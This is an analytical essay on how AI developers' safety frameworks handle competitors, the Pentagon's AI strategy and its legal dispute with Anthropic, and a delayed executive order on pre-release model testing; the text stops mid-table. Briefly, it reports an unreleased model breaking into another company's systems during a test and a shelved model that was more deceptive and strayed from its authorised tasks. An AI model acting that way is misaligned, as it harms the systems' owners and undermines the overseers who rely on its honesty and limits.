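OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated "High" for danger needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that danger.

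OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real limits, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Rivals can also affect a release decision when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. The internal group that advises on releases always considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group.

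Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. A blog review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the document as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026 OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, but it does not seem to have published a replacement by early December.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may consider which models are already public. If those are equally capable and have few safeguards, the framework says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause itself does not require the company to announce that it has used this reasoning.

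Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The latest version of the new policy took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

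Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and they can differ widely from its own commitments. For a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic recommends safeguards that would hold even against well-funded teams trying to steal or misuse the model. For its own part, it promises to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use.

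Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

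Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, which is when it would be under the most pressure to cut corners. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but this does not oblige it to pause.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
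| Version | April 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| What a rival must do | Build or release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Have a similar public model with few safeguards | Nothing yet; the company expects that some rivals may not follow |
| What changes | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that danger | The company may treat a release as adding little risk | Anthropic no longer promises to pause until it meets its own standard for safety |
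| Main check | Public notice, and safeguards stronger than the rival's | The company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable | Board approval if a decision relies heavily on comparison with rivals |

The revision was a smaller break from earlier policy than it may appear. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise its policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new policy adds public reports on the total risk from Anthropic's models every three to six months. It also still has practical effects, as Anthropic activated part of it in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*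 (2026).

### Why a careful company might keep going

If the most careful of several equally advanced developers stopped for a year because it could not make its next model safe, its competitors would release models just as powerful with weaker safeguards, and the public would face nearly the same danger as before. The careful company would lose customers, researchers and the ability to study the most capable systems, and legislators would have less reason to ask its advice. By the time it returned, the careless companies would have shaped both the technology and the rules. In its policy, Anthropic describes this outcome as one in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

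An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Around the same time, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

There is good evidence that a leading company can influence others. GovAI notes that company safety policies became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its safety reports parallel Anthropic's, and that it drew partly on Meta's framework when deciding which dangers to track. A company that had stopped competing in 2023 would probably have had fewer imitators. But competitors can copy a weaker policy as easily as a strong one, so Anthropic's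 influence also makes its retreat from a promise more damaging.

Anthropic also acted on a forecast. It concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". In the company's defence, a promise it expected to break would have misled anyone who relied on it, and dropping the promise during a crisis would have looked worse. Still, it could have kept the promise until a competitor actually went ahead without safeguards, as OpenAI's clause requires.

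### Added risk and total risk

The companies' clauses rely on the difference between total risk and added risk. Total risk is the chance of a catastrophe from all AI systems together. Added risk, which companies often call "marginal risk", is the part of that chance that one company's decision contributes. A company can be right that it adds little risk while the total rises a great deal.

In a hypothetical case, three developers each have a model that could help an attacker build a biological weapon. With strong safeguards on all three, the chance of a catastrophe over the next few years is 1 percent. An attacker needs only one poorly protected model, so the first developer to relax its safeguards raises the chance to 10 percent. The second and third to do so give the attacker more choice but little new ability, so each adds one percentage point.

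Each developer expects the other two to relax, so it compares a total risk of 11 percent if it doesn't relax with 12 percent if it does. It decides that relaxing would add only one point, and relaxes. By their own accounts, the three developers have added three points in total, but the risk has risen by 11.

Loss of control works differently because each company's system might escape control on its own. Suppose that each system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with strong safeguards and a 5 percent chance with weak ones, and that these chances are independent. The table shows both dangers.

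| Developers that relax | Misuse: total risk | Misuse: added by the last to relax | Loss of control: total risk | Loss of control: added by the last to relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | 3.0% | – |
| One | 10% | 9 points | 6.9% | 3.9 points |
| Two | 11% | 1 point | 10.7% | 3.8 points |
| Three | 12% | 1 point | 14.3% | 3.6 points |

With loss of control, a developer adds almost four points no matter how careless its rivals are, so their conduct is hardly an excuse. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. Under it, the company considers the safeguards on other public models when it assesses the release of a model that people could misuse, but not one that could automate AI research. In both cases, it compares its protection against theft with that of other companies.

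Developers' expectations about their rivals matter most for misuse. Suppose each developer thinks relaxing its safeguards is worth up to two percentage points of added risk. A developer that is sure its rivals will keep their safeguards keeps its own, because relaxing first would add nine points. If it is sure a rival will relax, it relaxes too. The same three companies, without any change in their values, can therefore end up with a risk of either 1 percent or 12 percent.

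If a developer has to decide before it knows what the others will do, let p be the chance that at least one of them relaxes. The risk it expects to add, in percentage points, is 9 − 8p, and relaxing is worthwhile when

**9 − 8p < 2, or p > 87.5 percent**

In this example, a developer has to be nearly 90 percent sure that its rivals will relax their standards before relaxing its own. This makes OpenAI's requirement to confirm what a rival has done valuable, because if all three companies followed it, none would relax first. Its requirement to stay more protective than the rival also limits how far standards can fall. But its test of whether a change would meaningfully increase overall risk measures only added risk, and the second and third developers in the example could both claim to pass.

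Anthropic's policy addresses the total risk in another way, by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. In the example, that would at least make the 12 percent public.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out a real benefit of taking part. A careful developer with a strong model might find safety methods that others adopt, or defend people against a rival's dangerous system. If that lowered the total risk by more than the developer added to it, it would be right to carry on.

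### Whether "someone else will do it" excuses an act

A company that adds little risk may still share responsibility for the total. In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title. He considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the world would be better without such work, but argues that someone equally able would otherwise take the job.

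Glover agreed that refusing a job does not directly prevent any harm if another scientist really would do the same work. But he thought people who use this excuse overlook side effects, such as the way one person's refusal can encourage others to refuse.

Glover was harder on the related excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has taken one villager's lunch. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager would notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argued that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. By the same reasoning, each of the three developers would be responsible for a third of the 11-point rise in misuse risk, or about 3.7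 points, instead of the one point it counted.

This doesn't fully answer the scientist, because refusing the job may change nothing, whereas a bandit who took nothing would leave some beans behind. Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, took up that problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argued that both still act wrongly, because together they kill him, and he would have lived if both had acted differently.

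Parfit's reply defeats the claim that a developer bears no responsibility because its rivals would have caused the same harm. It is less helpful to a developer deciding what to do when it can't influence its rivals. AI companies also usually claim more than Glover's scientist did, arguing that someone else would do the work less carefully.

Bernard Williams described that situation in 1973. His character George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and push the research harder. Someone who looks only at the consequences should tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as only one more item to weigh.

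Even if consequences are all that matter, George does good only if he slows the work or makes it safer. If he worked as hard as the zealot and his discoveries spurred on other laboratories, he would have no such defence. An AI company that gives George's reason for taking part therefore needs evidence that it lowers total risk by more than its own progress raises it.

### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026 although its competitors did not stop. The first slowdown followed a test in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, names a second cause, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires it to halt further development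 of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also began monitoring its most capable models, which uses about 20 percent more computing power. That is far more than the 1 or 2 percent of training costs that Scott Alexander expected safety laws to add. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

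Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

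These decisions show that a company in a close race can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though not necessarily for long. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so shelving the earlier model set it back only weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be careful, since few businesses want software that deceives them or exceeds its authority. Competitive pressure is more likely to override caution when a model is useful and popular but dangerous to people who are not the company's customers.

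The August episode also shows how much a voluntary policy depends on a company's own judgement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Once Astra came near the Critical level, OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework that defined that level. The new framework may be stricter. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Until the new framework appears, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept, tightened or dropped its clause about rivals.

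### The criticism of Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

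Anthropic's own policy supports part of this criticism. Under the policy, the automation of AI research calls for the company's most demanding recommendations, because every other danger could then develop very quickly. Anthropic has promised to delay at that point only if it is clearly ahead or all its competitors are careful. However, a company can fall short of an acceptable standard and still be more careful than the developers that would replace it, so the statement's label does not show whether the world would be safer if Anthropic stopped.

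Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly answered such criticism by arguing that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Amodei restated his opposition to a complete pause and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously".

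Amodei's answer explains why a careful company might do good by staying in the race, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic has reduced the total risk. The spread of safety policies since 2023 counts in Anthropic's favour. Nolan reports, however, that some safety researchers who have broken with the company argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to self-improving AI. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

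The laws a company supports are one test of its sincerity. If the only obstacle to restraint is that rivals won't join in, the company should welcome a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic recommends in its policy that independent bodies judge the safety arguments of every frontier developer, and Amodei has asked for mandatory federal rules. OpenAI's record is less consistent, since it supported the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Because a national law would not bind developers in other countries, a company could reasonably support one and keep an exception for foreign rivals, but none of the three companies has limited its clause to foreign rivals.

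## The Pentagon's AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the US government applied the rival argument to its own armed forces. The Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race. He told senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

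Hegseth did not define alignment. In a document about AI, the word most naturally means that a system behaves as intended. But elsewhere in the memorandum he writes of policies being "aligned" with each other, so he may also have meant that offices need not wait for full agreement. Either way, he ranked two risks without estimating them.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to be able to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, which will be a main criterion when it buys models. He named testing, certification and security approvals among the possible "blockers", and told officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive "non-statutory requirements". Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers" in a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

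Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of each system's effect on missions, though he did not ask for a count of failures.

### Which rules the Pentagon can waive

Hegseth did not list the requirements that the board could waive. What matters is whether Congress wrote a rule or the executive branch did.

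| Requirement | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic operational tests before a major weapon enters full production | Statute | No |
| Protecting government computer systems | Statute sets the duty; executive policy sets most of the steps | Only steps in the Pentagon's own rules |
| Senior review and rigorous testing of autonomous weapons | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | In principle, yes |
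| Extra internal approvals, forms and deadlines | Pentagon policy | Yes |
| The law of war and constitutional limits on searches | Treaties and the Constitution | No |

Some statutes allow exemptions, but Congress sets the terms. The law on operational tests covers major weapons programmes, which do not usually include a commercial language model that the Pentagon buys as a service. Officials can therefore drop most of the checks on such a model. Even where the law requires tests, fewer people oversee them, since Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half in 2025.

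The directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Hegseth did not mention the directive in the memorandum, though he ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his instructions.

### Faulty weapons and late ones

Militaries test weapons because faulty ones kill people on their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. A language model that helps choose targets could fail in a similar way, and every unit that used it would have the same fault.

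Delay also kills people. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured trucks designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007, and the bombs kept killing American troops in the meantime. It then bought thousands of the trucks before it had finished testing them. They probably saved many lives, which they could not have done if the Pentagon had spent the rest of the war perfecting them.

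An earlier failure supports both the case for more testing and the case for faster deployment. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a Patriot battery failed to track it. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a small error in its clock had grown to a third of a second. A long enough test would have found the fault. But the Army had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

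Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, similarly says the Pentagon has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. Soldiers also learn what a tool can do by using it, so an army that waits for a finished product may not have the skill to use it. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which both teams accepted the need to speed up development but disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would make the country safer or lead to escalation.

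### What the memorandum leaves out

Hegseth claimed that delay would do more harm than the constraints prevent, and whether an override is justified depends on that comparison. He did not name a rival country or estimate how long existing checks take, how many faults they catch, or how much any rival would gain. Officials may have made such estimates in secret, since parts of the strategy are classified, but outsiders cannot check them.

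Whether a safety test is worth the delay depends heavily on whether there is a war. Suppose that testing a targeting tool for three months has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. The test then saves two lives on average. In a war where the tool would save one life a month, the delay loses three lives, which is more than the test saves. In peacetime the tool might save only one life a year, so the delay loses a quarter of a life and the test is clearly worthwhile. Officials who judge every risk as if they were at war will skip the test in both cases.

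Hegseth had some reason to think this way. American forces had captured Venezuela's president six days before he issued the memorandum, and wars can start with little warning. But the possibility of sudden war is also a reason to test tools beforehand, when taking the time to do so carries less risk.

The advantage a rival gains from a testing delay depends on how far behind the rival is. If every new model waited three months for tests, American forces would always be using models at least three months old, but they would not fall further behind each year. Against a rival that deployed its models immediately, they would still have the better model if the rival was six months behind, but not if it was one month behind. This comparison leaves out training, data and equipment, which may matter more than the age of the model.

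The memorandum also applies Hegseth's claim to very different uses. Its projects include an AI service for the Pentagon's three million staff and AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The claim is plausible for a tool that drafts routine documents, because people can correct its mistakes and withdraw it, but it needs much more support for a tool that helps decide whom to attack.

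The Trump administration later set out clearer standards in a presidential memorandum. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust and controllable, brings testing inside the government, and makes assurance a contract requirement. If officials enforce those standards, they will give imperfect alignment more weight than it got in January.

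### The two uses Anthropic excluded

The January strategy also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", a term the Pentagon and Anthropic were already disputing. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

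Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A government that obeys every current law might therefore still use AI to watch its citizens far more closely than legislators imagined.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. If so, Anthropic's bans would not have delayed anything the Pentagon planned. But Parnell's assurance about weapons depended largely on policy that the Pentagon could change, and Anthropic wanted a promise in the contract.

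On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he said, he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

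Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged his actions in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had shown no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

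On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Restrictions in the model had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
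|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Less drastic measures | The record did not show that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could make a clean break |
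| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges plainly disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority's timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, supports its view because Anthropic had advocated restrictions on the use of AI since its founding, and the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin could point to the Pentagon's own risk memorandum, in which Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons.

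In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law covers deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its contract. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the 2018 law.

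### Speed or control

Much of the dispute had little to do with speed. When Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, Trump objected to a company dictating how the military fights, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. Both appealed to high stakes by saying the company was putting American lives at risk, but neither mentioned China or a race.

The Pentagon's actions also suggest that it cared more about control than speed. It was willing to spend up to six months removing a model it admired rather than accept limits on two uses it said it would not pursue. An official mainly worried about a rival's progress would probably have bought another company's model for the disputed uses and kept Claude for everything else.

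A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a supplier's veto might cause delay when minutes matter, such as during a missile attack. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception. Katsas similarly warned of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that commanders face too much uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

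The evidence that Anthropic could stop an operation was weak. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model already in use. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one military operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court relied more on Anthropic's ability to train future versions to behave differently.

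That risk is real, and the best protection is to test each new version before using it. The government's lawyers worried that a model might not do what its users wanted, which is a form of imperfect alignment. Yet Hegseth's January strategy lists testing among the things that may block progress and requires new models within 30 days. Replacing models faster gives a supplier more chances to change their behaviour and gives officials less time to notice.

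The government justified the designation partly by the need for speed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the Pentagon had not used a less drastic measure because it had to act quickly. The majority accepted that Hegseth could avoid "the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining each use of Claude. But the Pentagon then allowed 180 days to remove Claude, and it could have stopped buying it instead. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

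The Pentagon's claim to authority is stronger than its claim of urgency. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army would be hard to command if each of its suppliers had its own rules of war. This supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, but it does not require punishing a company for refusing its terms. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would now face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a threat. Other suppliers may drop safety limits they would otherwise have kept.

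Congress could resolve much of the dispute by writing limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

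## The executive order on model testing that Trump postponed in May 2026

Four months after Hegseth listed testing among the Pentagon's possible "blockers", other Trump administration officials drafted an executive order to encourage government testing of new AI models. Until then the administration had mostly removed AI rules. Trump repealed Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments (Pigman, 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*).

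The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the repeal. A week later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 had proved Trump right to repeal Biden's order. He argued that Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would restrict its own. R1 showed that American companies faced a serious competitor, but it was poor evidence that Biden's order had slowed them, because a company can report its test results and still release its model on schedule.

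In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan called for removing rules that hindered AI, but it also asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to work with developers on testing frontier models for national security risks.

### Why officials wanted an order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Hackers could have used it against banks, hospitals and power grids. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Anthropic shared Mythos with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies. The White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined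 OpenAI's plans less closely. So by May officials had no written rules but were already deciding who could use one company's model.

Administration officials disagreed about what should replace this arrangement. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one for approving new drugs, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Outside the government, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged the president to make testing mandatory.

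### What the draft contained

Most of the draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full, told agencies to protect their own computers. It also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which companies and the government would find and repair software flaws. The section on new models gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with four steps:

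1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer could ask whether a model it was building met that definition.
3. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners".
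4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

The 90 days would thus have ended with release to selected partners, and the public might have waited longer. The draft also stated that nothing in the section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026), the draft put off the question of what to do if testing showed that a model was dangerous.

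### The telephone call

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing on the afternoon of 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

Sacks, who also criticised the proposals to slow AI that autumn, had left his government post in March but still advised Trump. Officials had briefed Sacks that week and believed he supported the order. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) report in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, citing anonymous sources, that he began raising objections on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning. He told the president that companies were already cooperating, and that reviews before release would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with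 China. He also feared that a later government might make the voluntary process mandatory.

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump too. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, said the calls came only after Trump had decided to postpone the order. Their companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which favoured the voluntary system, so the industry was divided.

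Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* reports that Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead and that the order "could have been a blocker". Some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". These reasons could all have played a part. But the White House also changed the order's text, when it could have just chosen another date if attendance had been the main problem.

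### How good was the objection?

A 90-day wait is a real drawback. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, a developer that waited 90 days could see six other models come out first. If every model went through the process, testers would have about six to examine at once with a 90-day window, two with a 30-day window and one with the 14-day window that industry officials had requested. The NSA's threshold would have excluded some of those models, but Frazier and Rozenshtein also doubt that CAISI has enough staff for so much work.

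The order would have affected the US lead over China less than it affected customers. The draft concerned the release of models, so a developer could have kept training its next model and using the finished one for its own research during the wait. It would have lost up to three months of sales, which matter because they pay for research. But, as with the Pentagon's tests, a fixed wait does not grow from year to year. A developer that thought the wait too expensive could also have declined to take part, at least formally.

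Sacks's claim that companies already cooperated is partly right. According to the James Madison Institute, which opposed a formal review process, Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test models before release since 2024, and other laboratories had since agreed to do so. On his podcast that month, Sacks said that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were keeping models like Mythos from the public anyway. If companies were already taking these precautions, the order would have added little safety but also caused little delay, which weakens the claim that the country would lose its lead because of it.

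His stronger objection was that the voluntary process might become compulsory. A later president could mandate the offices, tests and habits it creates, and companies that sell to the government may not feel free to refuse even while it is voluntary. The draft's disclaimer offered some protection, and Just Security argued that an executive order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would have stopped any attempt. But the disclaimer applied only to one section of the order and left the government's other legal powers untouched.

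Frazier and Rozenshtein accept most of these drawbacks, including the danger that officials would favour some companies when choosing "trusted partners". They still think the order is worthwhile because of what advanced models could do to computer security. They argue that without it, the government would continue to get access through private deals with no stable rules, and a serious incident would push the White House to improvise under pressure. They predict that people who oppose careful rules now will face "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later.

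It is unclear how much the wait would have improved safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked what intelligence agencies could do in a few weeks to make a model safer. Testers can reduce the risk of hacking by using the model to find flaws in important software and having them repaired before attackers get the same tool. This would help even if the government never blocked a release, but it would do little about loss of control, which the draft order did not cover.

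### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days after postponing it. The published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the same title as the draft and almost the same wording.

| Item | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
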